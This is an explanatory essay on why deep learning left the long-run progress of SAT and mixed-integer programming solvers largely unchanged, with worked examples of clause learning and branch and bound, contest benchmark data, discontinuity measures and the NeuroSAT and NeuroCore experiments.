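# Why deep learning did not break long-run progress trends in search- and verification-heavy domains

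## How exact solvers work and what would count as a break in their progress

An exact solver is a program that either finds a solution meeting every constraint of a problem or proves that none exists. When the problem asks for the best solution, the solver also proves that no other is better. The two most important families here are SAT solvers and solvers for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). SAT solvers handle problems of pure logic, and engineers use them to look for faults in hardware and software designs. MILP solvers handle problems of cost and quantity. *Last fifty years of integer linear programming* (Clautiaux and Ljubić, 2025) lists transport, logistics, finance, telecommunications and manufacturing among their uses.

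Around 2012, deep learning began to transform image recognition, speech recognition and, a little later, language processing. Exact solvers kept improving over the same years at roughly their earlier pace. There are several possible explanations, and more than one can be true. Search may already have worked well because solvers get exact feedback, which left less for learning to add. There may have been no natural stock of training data, or decades of engineering may have made the existing programs very hard to beat. Solver progress may have depended on a kind of hardware that deep learning did not use. The usual scores may also compress large jumps so that they look like ordinary yearly progress. Weighing these explanations requires some knowledge of how the solvers work and what kind of break in their progress did not occur.

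### Satisfiability and clause learning

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a whole formula comes out true. Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", a literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause holds when at least one of its literals is true. Every clause must hold at once. One such formula is an instance, for example:

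1. not a, or not c, or d
2. not a, or not c, or not d
3. b, or c
4. not b, or c, or d

Four binary variables allow 16 assignments, few enough to try by hand, but each additional variable doubles the number. In *Integer programming solvers*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Vitercik (2024) calculates that a machine testing a billion assignments per second would take one second to try them all for 30 variables, more than 30 years for 60, and more than 30,000 years for 70.

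Modern SAT solvers avoid most of this work with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a method from the mid-1990s. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) describes it as a loop in which the solver decides, deduces and diagnoses. Here is one possible run on the four clauses above.

The solver first sets a to true as a guess. Nothing follows, because clauses 1 and 2 each have two literals still open. It then guesses that b is true, and again nothing follows. After it guesses that c is true, only d can make clause 1 true, so d must be true. Setting a literal to true because it is the only one left that can satisfy a clause is called unit propagation. But with a, c and d all true, every literal in clause 2 is false, which is called a conflict.

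The solver then looks for the cause. Clause 2 failed because a, c and d were all true, and d was true only because clause 1 required it once a and c were true. Combining the two clauses cancels d and leaves the new clause "not a, or not c". The new clause follows from the old ones, so adding it loses no solutions.

The new clause does not involve the guess b, so the solver undoes both c and b and jumps back to the point where only a had a value. There the learned clause makes c false, clause 3 then makes b true, and clause 4 makes d true. All four clauses now hold, so the search ends.

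The older method, plain backtracking, would have flipped the last guess and kept no record of the failure. Had it later come to try b false, clause 3 would have made c true and led it into the same collision. On four variables the saving is trivial. On a large formula one learned clause can rule out a great many repeats of the same mistake. (The "learning" in the name has nothing to do with machine learning: the solver keeps notes on a single formula, and nobody trains it on examples.)

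The method leaves open how far to trace a conflict back. In a six-clause example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, tracing it all the way to the last guess yields a clause with three literals, while stopping early yields one with two. The best solvers stop at the first point where the new clause contains just one literal from the latest round of guessing, because that allows the longest jump back. The method also leaves open which variable to guess next, when to restart the search while keeping the learned clauses, and which of those clauses to delete to save memory. Sensible rules for these choices affect how long the solver takes but not whether its answer is correct. These choices are the easiest place to add a learned heuristic, which is a rule for guiding search that is trained on data instead of written by hand.

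### Branch and bound

MILP is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear objective, such as profit, under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The basic method is branch and bound, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *IP Techniques 1. Branch and Bound* (2013) presents as the starting point for all solution techniques in integer programming.

Vitercik gives a small example that can be read as a choice among four projects with a budget of 10. The projects cost 8, 5, 3 and 2 and are worth 15, 12, 4 and 2, respectively. Each project must be done in full or not at all.

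The solver first drops that last rule and allows fractions of projects, which turns the task into a linear program that is much easier to solve. The best fractional plan takes five eighths of the first project and all of the second, for a value of 21.38. No plan made of whole projects can be worth more, because every such plan is also allowed under the looser rules. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, one that leaves out the first project and one that includes it.

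Without the first project, the best fractional plan takes all of the other three, which cost exactly 10 and are worth 18. This plan contains no fractions, so it is a real plan, and it is the best so far. With the first project, only 2 remains to spend and the bound is 19.8, so a plan worth more than 18 might still exist. The solver splits again, on the second project. Taking both costs 13, which is over budget. Taking the first without the second gives at most 17.67, even with two thirds of the third project included. Since 17.67 is less than 18, the solver prunes the whole branch.

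That branch contained real plans, such as choosing the first and fourth projects, which together cost 10 and are worth 17, but the solver never had to examine them. It proved that 18 is the optimum by solving five linear programs (the original, its two branches and two sub-branches), while the full search tree has 31 nodes. As in SAT, the order of the work is a matter of judgment, and Vitercik notes that which variable the solver splits on can have a huge effect on running time.

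### Checking the answers

A program can check a satisfying assignment quickly by reading through the clauses and looking for one true literal in each. The SAT Competition's *Output Format*, which sets out what entrants to the field's yearly contest must print, requires only the assignment as evidence that a formula is satisfiable.

A solver that answers "unsatisfiable" has no satisfying assignment to show, so it has to supply a proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives a small example for four clauses: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". The first step of the proof adds the clause "x". To check it, assume x is false. The first clause then makes y true, and the second clause fails, so x has to be true. The second step adds the empty clause, which has no literals and so can't be satisfied. With x true, the third clause makes y true and the fourth fails,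 so the formula is unsatisfiable. Each step comes with a hint that lists the clauses to use, in order, so the checker doesn't have to search.

Deciding whether an arbitrary clause follows from a formula is very hard, so proof formats admit only clauses that pass a narrow test like the one above, in which the checker assumes the clause is false, propagates, and looks for a conflict. *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) explains that the clauses CDCL learns pass this test by construction. For example, the clause "not a, or not c" from the earlier run passes because assuming a and c are true makes clauses 1 and 2 conflict. A solver can write down each clause as it learns it, and the log serves as the proof. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) defines the DRAT format, which also admits some clauses that do not strictly follow from the formula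 but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

An assignment or a proof of this kind is a certificate, meaning an output that a simple program can check, though the check can take a lot of computation. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) reports that this is true of DRAT proofs even with highly optimized checkers, and proposes that a fast checker add hints to the proof and a second, formally verified checker follow them. The 2020 SAT Competition used this method. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that solvers had 5,000 seconds per instance and the checker had 45,000 seconds per proof, and that the checker still ran out of time on a few proofs.

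The checks catch errors. Of the 64 solver configurations entered for the main track that year, the organizers disqualified six for printing assignments that did not satisfy the formula and demoted four more for invalid proofs. Checkers can also be wrong. Philipp found soundness defects in three of them, including DRAT-trim, the fast checker that the 2020 competition used.

Certifying an optimal result requires both the solution and a proof that no other solution is better. The 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle linear constraints over yes/no variables, has separate tracks with and without such proofs, according to the rules from CRIL, a French computing laboratory.

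### The deep learning transition

Deep learning works differently. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and it is trained by nudging those values, example after example, until the outputs improve. "The deep learning transition" means the spread of deep networks trained on large data sets with graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs are chips built for video games that perform thousands of simple operations at the same time, and Nvidia made them much easier to program for other purposes in 2006. The transition is dated to about 2012 because of AlexNet, an image-recognition network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. ACM SIGGRAPH's *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (2026) recounts that they trained it on two Nvidia GPUs. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* credits AlexNet with bringing together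 deep networks, big data sets and GPU computing for the first time. The date is approximate because the same group in Toronto had already had successes with speech.

### How contests measure solvers

Solver developers judge progress mostly by running solvers on a shared set of instances under a time limit. The simplest score is the solved count, the number of instances a solver finishes in time. Kissat-sat, which won the main track of the 2020 SAT Competition, solved 264 of 400 instances.

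The official ranking uses PAR-2, which the SAT Competition defines as the average running time over all instances, with each unsolved one counted as twice the time limit. A lower score is better. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, an unsolved instance counts as 10,000 seconds. Kissat-sat scored 3,926. Its 136 unsolved instances contributed 3,400 of that, and its running time on the 264 it solved contributed the remaining 13 percent or so. PAR-2 therefore depends largely on how many instances a solver solves, but speed can change the ranking. In the same contest, a solver that solved 248 instances took third place ahead of one that solved 250, because it was faster on many of them.

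A cactus plot gives more information than the solved count alone. In the form that Froleyks and colleagues use, the horizontal axis is the time allowed per instance and the vertical axis is the number of instances solved within that time. Each solver has a rising curve that ends at its solved count. The curves can cross, so which solver ranks higher can depend on the time limit. At 2,000 seconds the eventual runner-up had solved more instances than Kissat-sat, but at 5,000 seconds it had solved 253, fewer than Kissat-sat.

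Comparing these results from year to year does not show how much solvers have improved, because the instances change. The 2020 organizers took 300 of their 400 instances from new submissions, after discarding those that an older solver, MiniSat, could finish within ten minutes. Choosing instances this way keeps the set hard even as solvers improve. Measuring progress requires running old and new solvers on the same instances, preferably on the same machine.

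### Jumps, slopes and the use of learning

A break, in what follows, is either a jump in a long-run performance trend or a lasting change in its slope. A discontinuity is a jump worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The second definition comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for such jumps in the history of technology. Its calculation, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, is short:

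size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly gain − years since the last value

In the group's example, a measure growing by 2 units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The same calculation works for solvers. Suppose the best solver can solve 250 of a fixed set of 400 instances, and that number has been rising by 5 a year. If a new solver reaches 265 a year later, it is two years early, which most people in the field would call a very good year. To count as a discontinuity, it would have to reach 305, which is ten years early.

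AI Impacts fits an exponential trend to measures that grow by a constant percentage, so the faster a field is already improving, the larger a jump must be to count as a discontinuity. If solver speed had been doubling every two years, a ten-year discontinuity within one year would require a speedup of about 45 times. A tenfold speedup would be a major advance but would not qualify.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends and finds ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier course, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' fuller tally, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), covers 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had at least one of a century or more that the researchers judged a clear departure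 from the trend. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these shares are roughly an upper limit for trends in general. Still, 18 of the 38 had no jump of ten years or more, so it is not unusual for a field to have no discontinuity. AlexNet did not produce one in the error rate on its own benchmark, though the earlier trend there covered only two years.

By this measure, anything that starts from zero makes an infinite jump on its first day, as AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* acknowledges with the example of a new brand of scooter. The first learned program to solve some narrow class of instances would also count as an infinite jump, which is a reason to use broad measures that people cared about beforehand. The measure also records no discontinuity when a trend stalls for decades and then makes up the lost ground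 all at once.

The statement that deep learning "did not break" solver progress can mean that there was no jump or that the slope did not change. Land speed records show the difference. They contain no ten-year discontinuity when measured against linear progress across the whole series, yet their rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. Anyone looking only for jumps would have missed one of the sharpest changes in the collection. Jumps and changes of slope do tend to occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. But a gradual change in slope takes years of later data to confirm, so "no change of slope" is harder to establish than "no jump" and remains provisional for recent years.

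The third possible meaning, that solver researchers made no use of machine learning, is false. The lecture slides *Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* describe its use on combinatorial problems, including MILP, as "ubiquitous" over at least the previous five to ten years, and trace the interest to deep learning's successes with images, language and games. A lack of attempts therefore does not explain why the trend stayed steady.

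## What the record of solver progress shows

### Integer programming from 2001 to 2020

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) gives the most direct measurement for MILP. It compares commercial solvers from about 2001 with those from about 2020 on the same modern computer. The old group was CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK, and the new group was later versions of those three plus two newer products, Gurobi and COPT. For each instance, the comparison uses only the fastest time in each group, since a user with a hard problem would want whichever solver handles it best.

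The speed comparison covers the instances that both groups finished within 24 hours: 56 of 60 linear programs and 105 of 339 MILP instances. On these the new solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programming and about 50 times faster for MILP. To estimate what hardware had added, the researchers ran old code on a still-working Pentium III and on the new machine, which was about 20 times faster. Multiplying the two gives totals of about 180 and 1,000. Spread evenly over 20 years, the factors come to these yearly rates:

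| | Speedup over 20 years | Gain per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 | 16% | 4.6 years |
| Linear programming, algorithms only | 9 | 12% | 6.3 years |
| MILP, algorithms only | 50 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| Linear programming, total | 180 | 30% | 2.7 years |
| MILP, total | 1,000 | 41% | 2.0 years |

A MILP user who bought a new computer and solver every two years could expect each pair to be twice as fast as the last. On the same hardware, a solver would have had to be nearly nine times faster than the previous year's best to count as a ten-year discontinuity.

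Only part of the factor of 50 comes from better mathematics. The new solvers could use eight processor cores while the old MILP codes used one, and Koch and colleagues count parallel code as algorithmic progress.

In another respect the factor is much too low, because the average leaves out instances that the old solvers never finish. These instances have no old solving time to compare with the new one, yet they are the ones on which solvers improved most. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 instances in MIPLIB 2017, a standard MILP collection, within a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds to solve a typical one of these 149.

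Koch and colleagues report two separate results: a 50-fold speedup on instances that both old and new solvers could solve, and 62 percent of the collection newly solvable. They do not combine these into one speedup because the result would depend heavily on the time assumed for the 149 instances the old solvers did not finish. Counting those instances as solved at a one-hour limit gave a speedup of 37, and a 24-hour limit gave 335. Assuming ten times the 24-hour limit raised the figure to 1,647, and a hundred times raised it to 8,125.

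Some biases instead overstate progress. Developers tune their products on the public MIPLIB instances, which makes new versions look better than they are. People also tend to collect instances that somebody had trouble solving, and those have the most room for improvement.

Other estimates are far larger. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on MILP, cites a 780,000-fold speedup from software alone between 1991 and 2015, or about 76 percent a year. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the gain since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, including hardware, and attributes it to decades of small improvements rather than any single technique. These estimates vary too widely for any exact rate to be reliable.

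Koch and colleagues compare only two dates, so the rate of progress could have changed at any point in between. One way to look for a change is to combine their result with the earlier studies they list of CPLEX alone. CPLEX became 4.7 times faster between its 2002 and 2012 versions, or 17 percent a year. If MILP solvers gained a factor of 50 over the whole period, they must have gained more than a factor of ten after 2012, or about 34 percent a year. The annual rate of improvement would then have doubled just as deep learning arrived.

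That inference is unreliable because the 4.7 comes from one product and the 50 from the best of several, on different instances. Within the CPLEX study, the average speedup reached 78.6 on the instances that were hard for the 2002 version, so the choice of instances affects the measured speedup far more than the supposed bend does. Koch and colleagues expected diminishing returns because each new idea helped a smaller subset of instances, although every release still brought significant gains.

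A better test would follow successive releases on the same set of problems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes such a test, covering 21 years of CPLEX and Gurobi releases on fixed hardware. The gains were steady and faster than Moore's law, the long-run doubling of computing power. The paper also cautions that the head of Gurobi, who designed the benchmark, had an interest in showing progress, and that the gains look steady partly because they are averaged over many problems of different difficulty.

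### Thirty years of SAT winners

SAT has a much more detailed record. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) collected the winners of the field's contests since 1992 and a few other historic solvers. Some of the code survived only on its authors' old computers. The team repaired the code to work with a modern compiler, then ran every solver on the same machines, with the same 5,000-second limit, on the same six sets of contest instances, dating from 2002 to 2022. An extended version, *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), adds more solvers and the 2023 instances.

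The extended version reports how many problems each solver solved on each set, which allows a comparison of the decade before 2012 with the decade after. The table below uses the contest winners of 2002 (Limmat), 2012 (Glucose) and 2022 (a version of Kissat).

| Instance set | Size | 2002 winner | 2012 winner | 2022 winner | Gain 2002–2012 | Gain 2012–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 23 | 71 | 80 | 48 | 9 |
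| 2011 | 300 | 80 | 213 | 249 | 133 | 36 |
| 2019 | 400 | 27 | 184 | 256 | 157 | 72 |
| 2020 | 400 | 19 | 139 | 277 | 120 | 138 |
| 2021 | 400 | 35 | 193 | 290 | 158 | 97 |
| 2022 | 400 | 49 | 201 | 281 | 152 | 80 |
| 2023 | 400 | 79 | 156 | 232 | 77 | 76 |

The later decade added clearly fewer solved instances on five of the seven sets and more only on the 2020 set, while the two decades were level on the 2023 set. There is no general acceleration after 2012 in these results, but this does not prove that progress slowed. The 2002 and 2011 sets are running out of solvable instances, and the instances still unsolved are harder than those solved first. Limmat also stopped with an error on some instances, which exaggerates the first decade's gain.

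Progress is less even from year to year. Biere and colleagues describe mostly slow improvement, with jumps every three to five years. On the 2022 set, the 2008 winner solved 190 instances and the 2014 winner solved 205. The winner's count then rose by 32 from 2014 to 2016, by 8 from 2016 to 2019, and by 31 in 2020.

Both recent jumps came after deep learning took off in 2012, but their known causes are techniques that people devised and programmed, none of which needs a trained neural network. The 2016 winner alternated between two styles of search, one with frequent restarts for proving that no solution exists and one with few restarts for finding a solution. It also had a new rule for choosing the next variable. Biere and colleagues link the later gains to more aggressive simplification of the formula and to local search, which starts from a complete assignment and keeps flipping variables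 to repair broken clauses. An earlier jump, around 2005, came from simplifying the formula before the search begins.

These results do not amount to a discontinuity. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of instances in the 2022 set that contest winners could solve rose by about 6.3 a year. The 2020 winner solved 31 more than the 2019 winner, which is nearly five years of progress in one year and puts it about four years ahead of trend. Even this overstates the jump, because CaDiCaL, a 2019 solver that did not win its contest, already solved 266 instances, compared with 276 for the 2020 winner.

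### The dispute over stagnation

Biere and colleagues built the museum partly to answer the complaint that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades. João Marques-Silva made this complaint in a 2019 talk and Karem Sakallah at a 2023 seminar. The two had together created Grasp, the solver that introduced clause learning in the 1990s. Biere and colleagues reply that solvers are getting "faster and faster".

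The tables show that solvers have kept improving. On the 2022 instances, Chaff, a landmark solver from 2001, solves 47 and the best Kissat solves 284. This isn't just because newer contests use instances that suit newer solvers, since the solvers rank in much the same order on the 2011 set.

People can reasonably disagree about which advances count as breakthroughs. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reproduces solving times that Marques-Silva collected for a few well-known formulas. One formula took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times in two years. Marques-Silva picked the formulas to illustrate fast progress, and the hardware is unclear. Still, someone who remembers the arrival of clause learning could fairly regard everything since 2001 as refinement, since the solvers of the 2020s run the same basic loop.

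There is also some evidence that contest gains do not carry over to every use. Marques-Silva and two co-authors compared contest winners from 2016 to 2020 with the much older MiniSat on MaxSAT, where a program tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible by repeatedly calling a SAT solver on slightly changed formulas. They saw no improvement over MiniSat except on two families of instances. Biere and colleagues, who report this result, point to a different repeated-call task on which the newer CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin.

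They also disclose that all of them have organized or entered the SAT Competition, and that they benefit if newer solvers look better. Developers also test their solvers on past contests, so those who built a 2022 solver could have tuned it to the 2021 instances. These are good reasons to distrust small differences in the tables, but they can't explain a sixfold rise in the number of instances solved.

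### The pace before 2012, and chess

Grace's report provides a baseline for judging whether earlier trends continued. It was written just as deep learning was taking hold, so nobody could have chosen its cases with the later outcome in mind. It covers SAT, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research (which includes MILP) and machine learning. In many of these areas, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, and the gains were mostly fairly smooth from year to year.

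The rates varied a good deal. Some MILP solvers had doubled in speed each year. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. (The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results, and a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57 percent.) Go programs had improved by about one stone (the usual unit of handicap) a year. The largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year. Gains in machine learning accuracy had diminished steeply, though progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up.

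For SAT, Grace tracked 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that appeared in two consecutive contests among those of 2007, 2009 and 2011. The best time on them fell by about 19 percent a year, somewhat more than the 5 to 15 percent in the report's summary. The rate rose from 13 percent a year between 2007 and 2009 to 36 percent between 2009 and 2011. The 2011 computers may have been a little faster, though Grace doubts that this explains the difference. Since the measured rate nearly tripled before deep learning was a factor, a change of similar size after 2012 would not by itself be evidence of a break in the trend.

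Chess programs also depend on search, and their record is longer, though they are not exact solvers in ordinary play. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, the top rating never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress. The largest jump was four years' worth, in 2008, when the testers moved to a faster computer just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The faster computer accounts for part of that jump, but ratings also jumped on lists that had not changed their hardware, so the program accounts for some of it too.

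The Swedish series supports the claim of a steady trend only up to 2018. Neural networks for judging positions became common in the leading chess programs after that, so the series does not measure their effect on the trend.

### What kind of program wins now

The winner of the main track in the 2026 SAT Competition combined Kissat with Satsuma, a symmetry-breaking tool, and solved 276 instances. Many problems contain interchangeable parts, such as identical machines in a schedule, and a solver can waste time refuting the same arrangement again each time the parts are relabeled. Symmetry breaking adds constraints that leave fewer of these copies to search. Mallob, which runs many solvers side by side and shares learned clauses among them, also used Satsuma and won the contest for 32-core machines, solving 300 instances in a fifth of the time limit. These results come from SAtRes' *Our FLoC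 2026* (2026), a news page by the Karlsruhe research group that develops Mallob.

*SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024), from the University of Freiburg, reports that the SAT solver Kissat, which the university's researchers develop, won all three gold medals in the main track that year. Another version of Kissat won in 2025, though its developers had used language models to improve the code, according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026).

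In the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), Local-PB came first in both main tracks, solving 399 of 492 instances in the first and 369 of 585 in the second. Despite its name, it cannot rely on local search alone, because 244 of the 399 answers were "unsatisfiable" and local search never proves that no solution exists. The runner-up in the first track solved 398 instances, and the organizers advise against taking the rankings too seriously.

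The MiniZinc Challenge tests solvers on problems written in a shared modeling language, many of them from scheduling and routing. OR-Tools CP-SAT, a Google solver that relies on clause learning, won the gold medal in four of the five categories (MiniZinc, 2026). QiuQi-MIXSolver won the local search category.

The leading MILP solvers have changed, but they still use branch and cut, which is branch and bound with extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that COPT, OptVerse and TAYLOR, three recent products from Chinese companies, hold the top places on a widely followed MIPLIB benchmark. A user from 2011 would recognize the basic design of most of these solvers, whatever help their developers had in writing and tuning them.

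### How far the record can be trusted

Contest instances change every year, so the 2026 results can't extend the long-run series. To measure how much the sets differ, Fleury and Kaufmann ran the same version of CaDiCaL on all of them in *Life span of SAT techniques* (2024). It solved 558 of 600 instances from 2012 (93 percent) and 166 of 300 from 2016 (55 percent).

Even a fixed set of instances can favor particular programs. The 2023 SAT winner beat the 2022 winner by 53 instances on the 2023 set but lost to it by 9 on the 2022 set. Entrants have to submit some of the instances, and Biere and colleagues wonder whether several teams submitted problems that suited their own new techniques.

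Few series run long enough to be useful. The MILP comparison stops at 2020, the chess ratings at 2018 and the SAT museum at 2023. Other studies provide partial evidence. For example, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a "time leap" experiment in which algorithms and hardware contributed similar shares of two decades of SAT progress. None of these studies follows one fixed set of instances into the last three years. The absence of a ten-year jump is well supported for SAT up to 2023. There was probably no such jump for MILP either, but this is less certain because the evidence is coarser. The slope after 2020 remains an open question in both fields.

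The choice of domains is a more serious problem. Grace warned that the algorithms people write about may be the ones with unusually fast or slow progress, and noted that MILP had drawn attention only after its gains were known. She trusted contests more because their organizers commit to measuring progress before anyone knows the result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that some areas of computing stagnate while others improve quickly. Researchers are unlikely to write a 20-year retrospective on an area that stagnates.

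Choosing SAT and MILP because deep learning did not visibly disturb their trends introduces another selection effect. Both fields have exact feedback, little natural data, heavily engineered incumbent solvers and a dependence on ordinary processors. All four features accompany steady progress, so the two fields' records alone are not enough to determine which ones mattered.

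## The view that exact checking had already rewarded search

Exact feedback may explain the steady progress of SAT and MILP solvers. A solver can use extra computing power to try more candidates and get more results, and solvers were doing this long before 2012. Deep learning gave other fields a way to benefit from large amounts of computation, but on this view, solver developers already had one.

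SAT solvers get feedback very fast. Selsam's Stanford dissertation, *Neural Networks and the Satisfiability Problem* (2019), estimates that they average about ten thousand conflicts a second. Each conflict proves that some combination of guesses cannot work, and no person has to confirm it. A faster processor, or a data structure that allows more guesses per second, therefore leads fairly directly to more solved instances.

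In 2010, no program could check the label "cat" against a photograph, so letting an image classifier run longer and try more labels would have gained nothing. Extra computation could help only during training, and the methods of the time made little use of it there. When deep networks changed that, image recognition benefited from decades of hardware progress within a few years, whereas solvers had been benefiting from it year by year.

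Sutton's (2019) essay *The Bitter Lesson* gives this view some support. He argues that general methods that exploit computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and he names search and learning as two that seem to scale without limit. One of his examples, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive, deep search, and learning played no big role in it. By this standard, SAT and MILP solvers were already using a method that scales, search, while speech and vision researchers had to wait for learning.

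Sutton's example of Go fits this view less well, because exact scoring at the end of a game did not make learning redundant. Researchers spent decades on Go, and the great advance came when they combined search with learning from self-play. The difference may be how soon the program gets an exact result. A game of Go can last a couple of hundred moves, and until it ends the program needs some estimate of who is winning. A CDCL solver reaches a proven dead end about every tenth of a millisecond and can manage with much cruder guidance. Sutton also warns that built-in human knowledge helps at first but later holds a field back, and the hand-written branching rules in solvers are knowledge of this kind.

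### When a better guess pays for itself

Suppose a solver needs N steps to finish an instance and each step takes time t, for a total of Nt. A learned heuristic chooses better, so the solver needs only N/s steps, but consulting the heuristic makes each step take ct. The new total is:

(N/s) × ct = Nt × (c/s)

The learned heuristic saves time only when s, the factor by which it shrinks the search, is greater than c, the factor by which it slows each step. If it shrinks the search tenfold but makes each step take 20 times as long, the solver takes twice as long as before.

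Selsam writes that a SAT solver makes tens of thousands of assignments every second, while a single query to his neural network about an industrial-sized formula may take hundreds or even thousands of milliseconds, even with a GPU in the same machine. If a solver makes 20,000 assignments a second, and one in ten is a guess while unit propagation makes the rest, it makes 2,000 guesses a second, at half a millisecond each. If a query takes 500 milliseconds, consulting the network before every guess raises the time per guess to 500.5 milliseconds, so c is about 1,000. In the 5,000 seconds that the SAT Competition allows, the ordinary solver would make ten million guesses and the guided solver fewer than ten thousand, so each guided guess would have to be as useful as about a thousand ordinary ones for the guided solver to keep up.

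A solver can avoid this by consulting the network only a few times per run. If the network takes a total time Q, and the ordinary solver would have taken T, the guided solver takes T/s + Q. It comes out ahead when:

T > Q / (1 − 1/s)

A half-second query every 100 seconds adds half a percent to the running time, so even a tiny reduction in search would offset it. But occasional advice may not reduce the search by much.

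The same trade-off applies to slow heuristics without learning. Look-ahead solvers, an older family of SAT solvers, try out many candidate variables before each guess and measure how much each would simplify the formula. Selsam reports that they are far worse than CDCL on most industrial problems but perform best on many classes of hard synthetic ones. A hybrid called cube and conquer uses look-ahead for the first few guesses, which matter most, and CDCL for the rest.

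In principle, harder instances should favor the network. In *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) found that on random formulas the network's running time grew linearly with the number of variables, while solving time grew exponentially. When both ran on an ordinary processor, the network's running time became negligible above roughly 150 variables. If s stayed the same as instances grew, learned guidance would reduce total time on every instance hard enough to matter. The main thing to check in the experiments is whether it does stay the same.

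### From NeuroSAT to NeuroCore

Selsam and several colleagues developed NeuroSAT, which used no conventional solver. It represents a formula as a graph in which every literal and every clause is a node with its own list of numbers. In each round, clauses and literals that occur together exchange messages and update their numbers. The researchers trained the network on millions of random formulas with 10 to 40 variables, each labeled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The formulas came in pairs that differed in the sign of a single literal, one satisfiable and one not, so the network could not classify them using simple statistics.

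NeuroSAT was right on 85 percent of new formulas with 40 variables. The researchers could also read a correct assignment out of its internal numbers for 70 percent of the satisfiable ones, although they had never shown it an assignment. The network had learned a kind of search, and with 1,000 rounds instead of the 26 used in training, it solved nearly all of the satisfiable 40-variable formulas. With about four times the training rounds, it also solved a quarter of the satisfiable formulas with 200 variables.

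NeuroSAT was still far worse than the best solvers of its day. MiniSat, already an old program, needs only about ten backjumps to solve one of the 40-variable formulas. Selsam calls NeuroSAT "vastly less reliable than the state-of-the-art" and sees no way for this approach to beat CDCL. NeuroSAT also can't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. Ganesh, Seshia and Jha point out in *Machine learning and logic* (2023) that a predictor that is sometimes wrong needs another program to correct it before anyone can rely on its answers. Guo, Yan and colleagues add in *Machine Learning Methods in Solving the Boolean Satisfiability Problem* (2022) that NeuroSAT needed millions of training examples, all labeled by an existing solver, to handle very small formulas.

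NeuroCore, by Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner of Microsoft Research, put a simplified version of the same network inside real solvers. The network predicts which variables belong to an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that is contradictory by itself. The researchers expected guessing on those variables to produce useful conflicts sooner. To get training data, they broke competition problems and a few hundred scheduling problems into easier subproblems, solved those, and recorded which variables the proofs had used. This gave them more than 150,000 examples.

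At intervals the modified solver passes the formula and many of its learned clauses to the network, then resets its ranking of the variables to match the predictions. In MiniSat this happened once every 100 seconds. Between queries the solver's usual rule took over again. On the 400 problems of the 2018 SAT Competition, with the normal time limit, the results were:

| Solver | Solved without NeuroCore | Solved with NeuroCore | Gain |
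|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSat | 187 | 205 | 10% |
| Glucose 4.1 | 186 | 206 | 11% |
| Z3 | 161 | 170 | 6% |

On 303 hard scheduling problems, whose subproblems had been part of the training data, Glucose solved 20 percent more within an hour.

These are large gains by the standards of the field. Contest winners had been adding about six instances a year on a fixed set of 400, so a gain of 20 by the best solver would equal about three years of progress, but the experiment did not include the best solver. Selsam describes all three programs as state of the art, but MiniSat dates from the mid-2000s, newer programs had overtaken Glucose by 2018, and Z3 is a broader reasoning tool that was never a leading contest solver. The guided solvers also used 20 GPUs, shared among 400 simultaneous runs. The timings include the network's computation but not the time spent sending data to and from the GPU machines.

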